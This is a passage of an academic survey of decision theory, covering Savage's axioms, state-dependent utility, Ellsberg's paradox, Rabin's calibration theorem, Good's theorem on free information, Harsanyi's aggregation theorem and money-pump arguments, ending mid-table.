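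Utility then follows much as it did for lotteries, except that events with derived probabilities replace the given chances and the sure-thing principle replaces independence. Savage turned acts into lotteries and applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but Abdellaoui and Wakker show that this step is unnecessary. Either way, the probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Savage's full set of axioms, which also covers acts with infinitely many outcomes, implies that utility is bounded.

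### Infinitely many states and impossible acts

The infinitely many states that Suppes objected to come from the continuity axiom. In Savage's version, every event can be divided in any proportion, so there must be at least as many events as real numbers. Gaifman and Liu prove that a countable collection of events is enough. Abdellaoui and Wakker weaken the axiom to permit finitely many equally probable states, but only if the outcomes have no more than two levels of desirability.

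The acts are a bigger problem. John's table has two states and six outcomes, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to assign outcomes to states, and he can perform three of them. Savage's proof also requires preferences over the other 33. It assumes that every outcome has a constant act, which yields that outcome in every state. One of these acts yields a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. John can perhaps imagine this, but Gaifman and Liu object that he must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside the real possibilities. They show that two constant acts of unequal value are enough if we consider only acts with finitely many outcomes and assign utilities only to outcomes that some available act could produce. Their agent must still rank acts that combine parts of other acts, as in the businessman's impossible purchase.

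Some authors also doubt that states and outcomes are given in advance. Borhani and Green (2016), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, quote Savage's admission that what people think of as consequences are typically "in reality highly uncertain". For example, a six-egg omelette might cause food poisoning. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start instead from choices described in words, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, otherwise buy Google", and derive the states and outcomes along with the probabilities and utilities.

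This lets their theory cover people who respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues, 18% of people preferred radiation to surgery for lung cancer when told how many patients survived, and 44% did when told how many died. In Savage's approach, where the modeller lists the states, both descriptions refer to the same acts, so responding differently to them is inconsistent. Blume and colleagues allow a state in which "90 of 100 live" is true and "10 of 100 die" is not, so someone who fails to connect the two statements can satisfy their axioms.

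In *Savage Revisited* (1986), Shafer interprets the whole theory more modestly. He argues that analysing a decision by expected utility amounts to arguing that it resembles a gambler's decision in a game of chance, and that other arguments are sometimes more convincing. The impossible acts seem to be there to create this resemblance, since they let any outcome in John's kitchen go with any event, just as a casino can attach any prize to any event.

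### Anscombe and Aumann's shorter route

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the derivation by adding roulette lotteries, which have known "physical" probabilities. In their version, an act assigns a roulette lottery, instead of a definite outcome, to each state. JonahS writes in notes on their paper that they distinguish roulette lotteries from horse lotteries, which lack known physical probabilities, but are vague about what makes a probability physical.

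The wheel replaces the thousand small events. If the traveller is indifferent between winning Paris if it rains and winning Paris with a 35% chance on the wheel, with the village as the alternative in both cases, her probability of rain is 0.35. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define probability this way, assuming that any other pair of prizes would give the same number.

The full theorem applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to acts. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries in each state, so it makes no difference whether the wheel spins before or after the race. Take two states and write (X, Y) for the act that yields X in one state and Y in the other. An even mixture of (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) is the same act as an even mixture of (X, Y′) and (X′, Y). If V is the utility of an act, it follows that

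V(X, Y) − V(X′, Y) = V(X, Y′) − V(X′, Y′).

Replacing X′ by X therefore adds the same amount whatever happens in the other state, and V is a sum with one term for each state. Anscombe and Aumann then assume that the agent ranks lotteries in the same order in every state. By the uniqueness of expected utility, each term must be a positive multiple of one function u, apart from a constant. Those multiples, scaled to add up to 1, are the agent's probabilities. (A state in which the agent doesn't care what it gets has a multiple of 0.)

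The proof works with as few as two states, which makes it much easier to use than Savage's. But it assumes that the agent accepts the wheel's probabilities and obeys the independence axiom for gambles on the wheel. Like Savage's proof, it also requires the agent to have preferences over acts that assign any prize to any state.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

Richard Jeffrey removed the impossible acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by giving up the separation of states, outcomes and acts. His agent ranks propositions, according to how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. Each proposition has both a probability P and a desirability D, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

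D(A or B) = [P(A)D(A) + P(B)D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, if a wet trip to Rome has probability 0.1 and desirability 2, and a dry one has probability 0.3 and desirability 6, a trip to Rome has desirability (0.2 + 1.8)/0.4 = 5. The agent doesn't have to evaluate a dry trip in the rain. In Jeffrey's theory, the probabilities of states can also depend on what the agent does. Suppose a student reasons that she would rather not have studied whether she passes or fails, so she shouldn't study. Savage's theory has to exclude this use of the sure-thing principle by choosing states that her acts do not affect, whereas Jeffrey's theory allows "I study" to make passing more probable.

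The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. Apart from completeness, transitivity and continuity, it has two main axioms. The first is that "A or B" ranks between A and B when they exclude one another. The second uses a comparison to test whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B are equally desirable, and C is better than both and excludes both. If A is more probable than B, then "A or C" is worse than "B or C", because C is less likely given "A or C" than given "B or C". The axiom is that if A and B are equally probable by this test for one such C, they are for every such C. Bolker also needs propositions that can be divided without end, so this theory, like Savage's, requires infinitely many possibilities.

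The test only compares propositions that are equally desirable, so the probabilities are less determined than in Savage's theory. Suppose a train is equally likely to be on time, which has desirability 1, or late, which has desirability −1. The ranking would be the same if being on time had probability 3/4 and desirability 2/3, and being late had probability 1/4 and desirability −2. In general, if a proposition has desirability D, we can multiply its probability by 1 + D/2 and divide its desirability by the same factor. Doing this for every proposition preserves the ranking, provided that a certainty has desirability 0 and nothing has a desirability of −2 or less. The ranking determines the probabilities only if desirabilities are unlimited in both directions. Gaifman and Liu consider Jeffrey and Bolker's system a better and more systematic version of Ramsey's approach, though one with serious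 problems of its own.

### When an outcome's value depends on the state

Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Someone who would rather win $100 if she stays healthy next year than if she falls ill may think she will probably stay healthy, or she may expect to have more use for the money if she is healthy.

Suppose an agent gives each of two states a probability of 1/2 and has the utility function u. An act that yields X in one state and Y in the other has an expected utility of ½u(X) + ½u(Y). Now suppose the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and that outcomes have utility 0.75u in the first state and 1.5u in the second. Since 2/3 × 0.75 and 1/3 × 1.5 are both 1/2, every act has the same expected utility as before. We can do this with any other nonzero probabilities if we rescale the utilities in each state to keep these products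 the same. We therefore can't tell the two descriptions apart from the agent's choices between acts. Seeing how the agent chooses after learning that some states are false doesn't help either, because the products of probability and utility keep the same proportions.

Savage's axioms exclude some ways that utility can depend on the state. An agent that prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun violates the axiom that outcomes rank the same way in every event. But the axioms permit multiplying all utilities in a state by a positive number, because this does not change how outcomes rank in that state.

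Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made this point in 1990 with an example about currencies, which *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) recounts. Suppose a euro will be worth $1 if the incumbent wins an election and $2 if the challenger wins. A trader who cares only about dollar value is indifferent between $100 if the incumbent wins and $100 if the challenger wins. If we treat a sum in dollars as worth the same to her whoever wins, her probability for each result is 1/2. But she is also indifferent between €200 if the incumbent wins and €100 if the challenger wins. If we instead treat a sum in euros as worth the same to her whoever wins, her probability that the challenger wins is 2/3. Both descriptions predict her trades equally well, but they assign her different beliefs about the election.

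Assuming that utility is the same in every state would fix the probabilities, but Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni's verdict that this assumption is a convention with no implications for choice. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that standard theorems misdescribe agents whose utilities depend on the state, and suggest that real people are such agents. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, adds that if utilities can also depend on the act, the same preferences have infinitely many more representations.

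One reply is to ask the agent to compare options it could never be offered. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalizes a result of Karni and David Schmeidler, adds preferences over lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and an outcome. For example, the agent might compare being ill with $1,000 to a lottery with equal chances of being healthy with $100 and being healthy with nothing. These comparisons show how much outcomes are worth in one state relative to another, so the probabilities are unique again, at least among states where the outcome matters. But no experimenter can let anyone choose whether to be ill. Baccelli argues in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that every complete solution must also use preferences that go beyond choices.

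The economist Jacques Drèze proposed still using choices, but those of agents who can influence which state occurs, because an agent that works harder to bring about a state when more money depends on it reveals something that a spectator's bets do not. *State-dependent utility and decision theory* surveys both approaches. Robert Nau gave up on choices altogether and thought we should treat probability as a basic notion and rely on what people say. All these replies concede the objection to Savage's original result, which was supposed to recover beliefs from preferences over acts alone.

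### Ellsberg's urn

When utility is state-dependent, too many probability functions fit an agent's choices. Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no probability function fits. In the version on the economics website EconPort, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
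| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, and prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow". If they maximize expected utility, the first preference implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so black is more probable than red, which contradicts the first. The contradiction remains if the utility of winning depends on the colour drawn. If a win adds r, b or y to expected utility depending on the colour, the choices require both r > b and b + y > r + y.

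The choices violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what yellow pays, and within each pair yellow pays the same. A defender of Savage can say people should change their minds when they notice this. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, thought many reasonable people would not want to. He described their behaviour as "deliberate and orderly" and argued that it follows a simple rule, even though one cannot infer probabilities from it.

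*On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) describes the two best-known theories that accommodate these choices. In max–min expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, an agent has a set of probability functions and judges each act by its lowest expected utility under any of them. For the urn, the set might include every function that gives red 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red then has a worst-case chance of winning of 1/3, compared with 0 for black. A bet on "black or yellow" has a worst-case chance of 2/3, compared with 1/3 for "red or yellow". The agent therefore prefers the first bet in each pair, as people do.

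Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler axiomatized in the same year, gives each event a single weight, but the weights of mutually exclusive events need not add up to the weight of their union. Black and yellow might have weights of 1/4 each and "black or yellow" a weight of 2/3. If red has a weight of 1/3 and "red or yellow" has 7/12, the agent again prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". An agent that instead gives up completeness, and prefers one bet to another only if every probability function in its set agrees, has a preferential gap between red and black and another between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". It obeys the sure-thing principle, but it doesn't have the strict preferences that Ellsberg described.

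State-dependent utility is also somewhat less of a problem for identifying the probabilities of max–min agents. Such an agent evaluates different acts with different probabilities, so rescaled utilities that offset a change of probabilities for one act may not offset it for another. Baccelli proves that if the agent uses enough sufficiently different probability functions, and utilities may depend on the state but not on the act, only one set of probability functions fits its choices. The urn example does not meet this condition, because its three colours would require three functions and only two are ever the worst case. He concludes that choices do not identify beliefs at all for agents that maximize ordinary expected utility. Even the sets of probabilities that choices do identify are hard to interpret as pure belief, because they also reflect how much the agent dislikes uncertainty.

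## What follows from the axioms without being assumed

People who accept each axiom on its own can still be surprised by what the axioms imply together. Some of these implications follow from the axioms alone, but others need a further premise, such as that outcomes are amounts of money, and sometimes that premise is the one to doubt.

### One trade-off determines the rest

Because the traveller's indifference curves in the triangle of lotteries are parallel straight lines, a single trade-off determines all the others. If a 7-point higher chance of Paris exactly makes up for a 3-point higher chance of the village at one point in the triangle, it does so everywhere in the triangle. For example, she must then find two lotteries equally good if one gives chances of 10% for Paris, 80% for Rome and 10% for the village, and the other gives 45%, 30% and 25%.

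None of the axioms says this directly. Independence compares two lotteries with smaller copies of themselves, made by mixing in a third. But consider these two choices:

| | Paris | Rome | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Going from A to B changes the probability of each outcome by the same amount as going from C to D. Independence does not apply directly, because neither pair comes from mixing the other with a third lottery. Still, anyone who prefers B to A must prefer D to C, because an even mixture of B and C is the same lottery as an even mixture of A and D. Suppose someone prefers B to A but finds C at least as good as D. Replacing A with B in the mixture of A and D improves it, and then replacing D with C does not make it worse. The result is the original lottery, which would have to be better than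 itself.

Lim and Strzalecki call the general rule strong independence. Under it, if the difference between two lotteries is a positive multiple of the difference between two others, the agent must rank both pairs the same way. The choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953 break this rule.

The rule also constrains safety policy, whatever the planner's utility function. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, considers a disaster with probability p and loss L. Replacing one large nuclear plant with two smaller ones may roughly double p while reducing L. The expected loss of utility is p times the disutility of L, so a planner who is indifferent between a 1% chance of losing 100 lives and a 2% chance of losing 60 must also be indifferent between a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 4% chance of losing 60.

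### Aversion to risk

When outcomes are amounts of money, an agent is risk-averse if it always finds a lottery's average payout, received for certain, at least as good as the lottery. *Attitudes toward Risk* (Wolitzky, 2015) states the theorem that an expected utility maximizer is risk-averse if and only if its utility function is concave, meaning that the graph never bends upwards.

For lotteries with two prizes x and y, risk aversion requires that u(px + (1−p)y) ≥ pu(x) + (1−p)u(y) for every p, which is the definition of a concave function. We can extend this to more prizes by combining them two at a time.

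An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount of money values an even chance of $100 or nothing the same as $25 for certain, since both have an expected utility of 5. An agent whose utility is the amount itself values the lottery the same as $50, and one whose utility is the square of the amount values it the same as about $71. All three agents obey the axioms. So does someone whose utility function is concave at low levels of wealth and convex (bending upwards) at high ones. As Machina recounts, Milton Friedman and Savage used such a function in 1948 to explain why the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

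Two people can refuse the same gambles for different reasons. One finds a second $1,000 less useful than the first. The other finds both equally useful but hates uncertainty. If they make the same choices, the theorem gives them the same concave utility function, so the function does not show how much good the money does them.

If a concave utility function is smooth, any short stretch of it is nearly straight, so a risk-averse agent is almost neutral about small risks. Wolitzky derives two results of this kind. A risk-averse investor always puts some money into a risky asset if its expected return is higher than a safe asset's. A risk-averse customer never insures against the whole loss if the insurer charges more than the expected payout.

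### Rabin's calibration theorem

Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, worked out how much large-scale caution we must attribute to someone who is noticeably cautious about small bets. Suppose Carla refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich she is. Suppose also that she maximizes the expected utility of her total wealth and that her utility function is concave. Refusing the bet when her wealth is w means that

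u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Marginal utility is the extra utility per extra dollar. Because u is concave, the left side is at least 110 times the marginal utility at w + 110, and the right side is at most 100 times the marginal utility at w − 100. So each $210 rise in her wealth cuts her marginal utility to at most 10/11 of what it was. If she were $21,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than a ten-thousandth as much to her as it is now.

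This limits how much utility any gain can add. The limit is easier to compare with a loss of $1,000 if we count money in blocks. Let r be the utility of the last $100 she has.

- The first $110 she could gain is worth at most r, because she refuses the bet. She would also refuse it if she were $110 richer, so the second $110 is worth at most as much as the top $100 of the first block. By concavity, that is at most 10/11 of the first block. Each further block is worth at most 10/11 of the one before, so all possible gains together are worth at most r(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + ...) = 11r.
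- The first $100 she could lose is worth r, and by concavity the second is worth at least r. She would also refuse the bet if she were $200 poorer, so the third $100 is worth at least as much as the $110 just above it, which is worth at least 1.1r. The value rises by at least a tenth every two blocks in this way. Losing $1,000 therefore costs her at least 2r(1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or about 12.2r.

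Since 12.2r is more than 11r, Carla refuses an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum whatever.

The assumption that Carla refuses the small bet at every level of wealth may be too strong. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth refuses it only if she has less than $1,100. But a much weaker assumption leads to a conclusion that is hardly more plausible. If we know only that Carla would refuse the small bet at any wealth from $800 below her present level to $11,000 above it, the same calculation implies that she would refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain $1.6 million.

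### Which premise is false?

Many people would refuse the small bet over that range and still risk $1,000 for an even chance of $1.6 million. At least one of the premises must be false of them, but the derivation does not show which. It used all the axioms at once, through the expected utility formula, and also assumed that utility is concave and depends on total wealth.

If a derived consequence is false, at least one of the premises used to derive it is false, but finding which one takes further evidence or argument. Testing consequences is still worthwhile, because a consequence may be easy to observe when the axioms are not, and because a person's choices can violate the axioms jointly without visibly violating any one of them.

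Rabin's result may depend on the assumption that utility is a function of total wealth. Schechter (2006), in another paper called *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarizes a reply by Cox and Sadiraj that the problem affects the expected utility of wealth but not the expected utility of income. Suppose Carla's utility depends on gains and losses, and each dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained. Whatever her wealth, she refuses to risk $100 to win $110 on a coin flip, since −200 + 110 is negative, but she accepts a risk of $1,000 to win $2,500. Rabin's derivation fails for Carla because her refusals at different levels of wealth all give the same inequality.

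The axioms permit this, because they do not specify what counts as an outcome. But it makes Carla's choices depend on her starting point. With $10,000, she refuses an even chance of ending up with $9,900 or $10,110. Suppose she starts with $9,900 instead and must choose between a certain gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $210 or nothing. The gamble's average gain is $105, so she takes it. Her possible final levels of wealth are the same in both cases. Most people who defend expected utility as a standard of rationality would not want to defend that pattern, so the reply works better for describing how people choose than for advising them.

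Another possible cause of the odd result is the independence axiom, which Ahmed and Salow blame in *Don't Look Now*. But Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general theories that do without expected utility, so dropping independence is not enough to avoid the problem.

Experimenters can better identify which axioms fail by testing them in stages. Dembo and colleagues first measured how far each subject's choices were from fitting any ranking that favours higher chances of better outcomes, and then how much further they were from fitting expected utility. For 85% of subjects, the first distance was larger than the additional one. An experimenter who had tested only expected utility might have blamed the independence axiom for failures that mostly had other causes.

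### Bounded utility

Carla's utility has an upper limit because of how she treats small bets. Savage's full set of axioms imposes both an upper and a lower limit on the utility of every agent that satisfies them, because of the last axiom, which covers acts with infinitely many outcomes. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers one act to every possible outcome of a second act must find the first act at least as good as the second. The proof that utility is limited also relies on Savage's assumption that the agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states.

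Savage's axioms imply that utility has both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose it had no upper limit. Then there would be an act whose prize depends on how many tosses a coin takes to land heads, worth at least 2 units of utility for one toss, 4 for two, 8 for three, and so on. Each possibility adds at least 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, and the agent prefers this act to any single outcome. Now replace the prize for heads on the first toss with a better one. The new act must be strictly better, because it improves the result in an event with probability 1/2 and changes nothing else. But the agent prefers each act to every outcome the other could yield, so by Savage's last axiom they are equally good, which is a contradiction. A similar argument rules out utilities with no lower limit.

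The coin game comes from the St Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle. In Machina's version, the prizes are $1, $2, $4 and so on, so the average payout is infinite, but few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli's solution was a utility function such as the logarithm of wealth. A person with logarithmic utility and $50,000 in wealth values the game at about $9. But the logarithm has no upper limit, so prizes that grow fast enough make the expected utility infinite again. Savage's axioms therefore exclude Bernoulli's function if wealth can be arbitrarily large.

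A limit on utility affects which sacrifices an agent will make. Suppose an agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1, its current utility is 0.5, and a sacrifice would lower it to 0.499. Then the agent will not make the sacrifice for a one-in-a-thousand chance of any prize, even one that benefits billions of people. Some may welcome this and others may find it callous, but it is strange that it follows from an axiom about ranking infinite gambles.

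Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not require bounded utility if every lottery has finitely many prizes. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms that also cover some lotteries with infinitely many prizes. These axioms guarantee that every lottery under consideration has a finite expected utility, but do not force utility to be bounded. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* argues that some acts may have no expected utility, just as some functions have no integral, and that anyone who cites Savage's axioms as proof of a bound needs a separate reason to accept one. That seems right, since the bound depends on requiring the agent to rank acts that it could never be offered.

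### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected utility maximizer never lowers its own expected utility by gathering free information before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

Ahmed and Salow explain the value of free information with a $1 bet at even odds on the horse Red Rum. Suppose a bettor thinks Red Rum has a 50% chance of winning, so that betting and not betting are both worth $0 to her. A tipster offers her a free forecast. She expects him to predict a win half the time, and thinks Red Rum's chance is 70% if he does and 30% if he doesn't. If she listens, she will bet only after a favourable forecast, so before hearing it she values the opportunity at 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20.

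The general proof starts from the fact that an act's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each possible answer, weighted by the answers' probabilities. An agent that learns the answer can choose the act with the highest expected utility given that answer. The weighted average of these highest expected utilities cannot be lower than the expected utility of any single act, because the agent could have chosen that act whatever the answer was.

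The proof of Good's theorem needs several conditions besides the axioms. Getting the information must not take away anything the agent cares about, including time and the pleasure of a surprise. Looking must not affect the events that matter, as it might if an opponent saw her peek at his cards. She must expect to revise her probabilities by conditionalization, which means replacing each probability with her earlier probability given what she learned. She must also learn exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive answers. As Ahmed and Salow note, the proof is valid, so every counterexample must violate a premise, although the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false".

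One counterexample comes from a case by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell the position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she gives "even" a probability of 2/3, although the number is odd. If the number is even, she likewise comes to favour "odd". Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that yields $1 if the number is even, or 60 cents for the equivalent bet on odd. Without looking, she values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither, but if she looks, she is certain to buy the losing one.

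The true position is always the middle one of the three that her glance leaves open, but she cannot tell this because the example assumes that she does not know exactly which three those are. What she learns at 53 overlaps with what she would learn at 52, so the possible answers are not mutually exclusive. Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow do not settle the matter, but they say that a theorem that depends on that claim is not a platitude.

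Agents that violate independence are another exception. Suppose a man prefers X to Y, but prefers an even chance of Y or Z to an even chance of X or Z. A coin toss will give him either Z or his choice of X or Y. If he chooses before the toss, he chooses Y. If he first sees that he didn't get Z, he chooses X. Looking first therefore gives him the even chance of X or Z, which he likes less, so he would rather not look. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given plausible rules for how they choose.

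Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that still holds in the clock case and for agents that violate independence. It says that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, even if it never learns the answer. For example, it could program a computer to place one bet if the clock's number is odd and another if it is even. Using the program is never worse than choosing a single bet, because the program can also place the same bet in both cases.

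### From individual to social preferences

The economist John Harsanyi applied the axioms to whole societies in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the three conditions of his aggregation theorem for a fixed population. The first two are that each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the expected utility axioms and that the overall, or social, ranking does too. The third, which economists call a Pareto principle, is that a lottery at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is also strictly better for someone. It follows that the social ranking maximizes a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person.

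The main idea of the proof is that two lotteries must be equally good overall if they give every person the same expected utility. Social expected utility therefore depends only on individual expected utilities. An even chance of two lotteries gives each person, and society, an expected utility halfway between those of the two lotteries. The same holds for any other proportions, and only a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant, behaves this way.

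The result is strong enough to rule out an option that seems a natural compromise. On their joint trip, Ann likes Paris best and Ben likes the village best, and each gives their own favorite a utility of 1 and the other's favorite 0. Rome has a utility of 0.7 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben, and no choice of weights makes it the best of the three. A lottery with a 75% chance of Paris and a 25% chance of the village gives Ann an expected utility of 0.75 and Ben 0.25, so both prefer it to Rome. A planner who obeys the axioms must then prefer the lottery too, and must therefore prefer at least one of Paris and the village to Rome.

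If Ann and Ben have equal weights, the planner must be indifferent between Paris and the village, and also between sending both to Paris and tossing a coin for the destination. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. A planner who prefers the coin toss for this reason violates independence.

The Pareto principle is less convincing when people have different beliefs. Two men may both want a duel because each is sure he will win. The philosopher John Broome notes that Harsanyi's own proof assumes objective probabilities that everyone knows, which excludes such cases.

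Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent preferences between gambles and need not measure well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives two people a well-being of 36 each, and another gives one of them 100 and the other 0. The first policy has more total utility, 12 against 10, although the second has more total well-being, 100 against 72. The theorem would then favour equality where utilitarianism does not. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the objection to the claim that von Neumann–Morgenstern theory is ordinal, whereas utilitarian conclusions need a scale on which differences are meaningful.

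Harsanyi replied that a planner who adds up these utilities but refuses to call them welfare is a utilitarian in disguise. Greaves defends him on different grounds, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to any one numerical scale, so Harsanyi was free to choose one, and that the dispute is semantic. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) instead add assumptions to the theorem that give its conclusion utilitarian content. Both responses add something to the axioms, so Sen was right that the axioms alone do not establish utilitarianism. Greaves accepts the further objection that even if utility measures each person's well-being, the theorem allows unequal weights, whereas classical utilitarians count everyone equally.

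### What does not follow

The axioms do not give an agent any particular goal. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the utility function can be any function on the outcomes, so an agent that cares only about how many cars in Oslo are red can satisfy every axiom. (Whether it then pursues that goal in the ordinary sense is a separate question.)

The axioms do not imply selfishness. Harsanyi's planner maximizes expected utility and cares about everyone, and a private person can do the same if her outcomes include what happens to other people. The axioms also do not imply neutrality towards risk. An expected utility maximizer is neutral only about risks measured in its own utility, and it can be cautious or reckless with money, depending on the shape of its utility function.

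The axioms do not require patience, because an outcome can include when things happen. Someone who prefers $100 today to $200 next year breaks no axiom, and neither does someone who would wait ten years for one more dollar.

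## Money pumps, Dutch books and dominated strategies as arguments for the axioms

The theorems show what follows if an agent obeys the axioms, but not why it should obey them. The usual argument for obeying them is that an agent that breaks them can end up with a dominated strategy, a plan that is worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. In a money pump, this happens through a series of trades, and in a Dutch book, through a set of bets.

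### A pump for cyclic preferences

The earlier committee of three prefers, by majority vote, Paris to Rome, Rome to the village and the village to Paris. Suppose it has a booking for Paris, and a salesman charges $1 for each change. The committee pays $1 to change to the village, another $1 to change to Rome and another $1 to change back to Paris. It now has its original booking and $3 less, and the salesman can start again. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces this argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, in which a job candidate has cyclic preferences among three academic posts that differ in rank and salary.

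Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most thorough defence of such arguments. He tries to support all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with money pumps, and spells out what each pump assumes. The committee's pump assumes that a $1 fee doesn't change the committee's rankings, so that it still prefers Paris minus a dollar to Rome. Gustafsson argues that some fee is small enough, because anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin. An agent that doesn't care about money can give up something else it values.

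The pump also works only if the committee is short-sighted. If it knows all three offers in advance, it can work backwards from the last one, which economists call backward induction or sophisticated choice. At the third offer it would pay to change from Rome to Paris. Changing to Rome at the second offer would therefore leave it with Paris at a total cost of $3, and it would rather keep the village at a cost of $1. So it accepts the first offer and refuses the second, having paid $1 for a trip it prefers to Paris, which is no loss by its own standards.

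An agent can lose money to someone who knows more than it does even if nothing is wrong with its preferences. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. He and Wlodek Rabinowicz found a pump that still works under this condition. The committee again starts with Paris, and the salesman makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the committee accepts one.

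1. Keep Paris and pay $1.
2. Change to Rome for free.
3. Change to the village for free.

At the third offer, the committee would take the village. At the second, it is therefore choosing between Rome and the village, and it would take Rome. So at the first, it is choosing between Paris less $1 and Rome, and it pays the dollar. But it could have kept Paris for free by refusing all three offers. If small sums never change its rankings, a longer series of offers can raise the payment above $1 million.

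One objection to backward induction is that the committee would reach the third offer only after choosing irrationally, so it has little reason to trust itself to choose rationally there. Gustafsson avoids this objection with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the committee could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. Then it would expect to take the village there, so refusing Rome was irrational after all. Suppose instead that it could reach only the second offer without choosing irrationally. Then it would have to take Rome there, so refusing to pay $1 was irrational, and the only rational choice is to pay at once.

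### Ties

Transitivity also forbids some preferences that are not strictly cyclic. A coffee drinker who dislikes sugar, and can taste a difference of twenty grains but not of ten, has such preferences. If he starts with an unsweetened cup, he may swap it for a ten-grain cup, swap that for a twenty-grain cup, and then pay a cent to get the unsweetened one back. But his preferences don't require him to accept the swaps, and if he foresees the last offer, he has a good reason to refuse the first.

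Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. The three-offer pump is forcing for the committee, but in the coffee swaps rationality only permits the choices that lead to a loss. The simplest pump against preferential gaps isn't forcing either, and Gustafsson's forcing version needs additional assumptions.

Small fees can turn the drinker's ties into strict preferences. Suppose the twenty-grain cup is free, the ten-grain cup costs 1 cent and the unsweetened cup costs 2 cents. He prefers the twenty-grain cup to the ten-grain cup, because he can't taste the difference and saves a cent. For the same reason, he prefers the ten-grain cup to the unsweetened one. But he prefers the unsweetened cup to the twenty-grain cup, because he can taste twenty grains and thinks avoiding them is worth 2 cents. He now has a strict cycle, so the forcing pump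 works on him.

This assumes that any fee breaks a tie, which Gustafsson admits is a special case of transitivity. He also gives an argument that avoids this assumption. Suppose a draw from three numbered balls decides which cup the drinker gets:

| Gamble | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Unsweetened | Twenty grains | Ten grains |
| Y | Twenty grains | Ten grains | Unsweetened |
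| Z | Ten grains | Unsweetened | Twenty grains |

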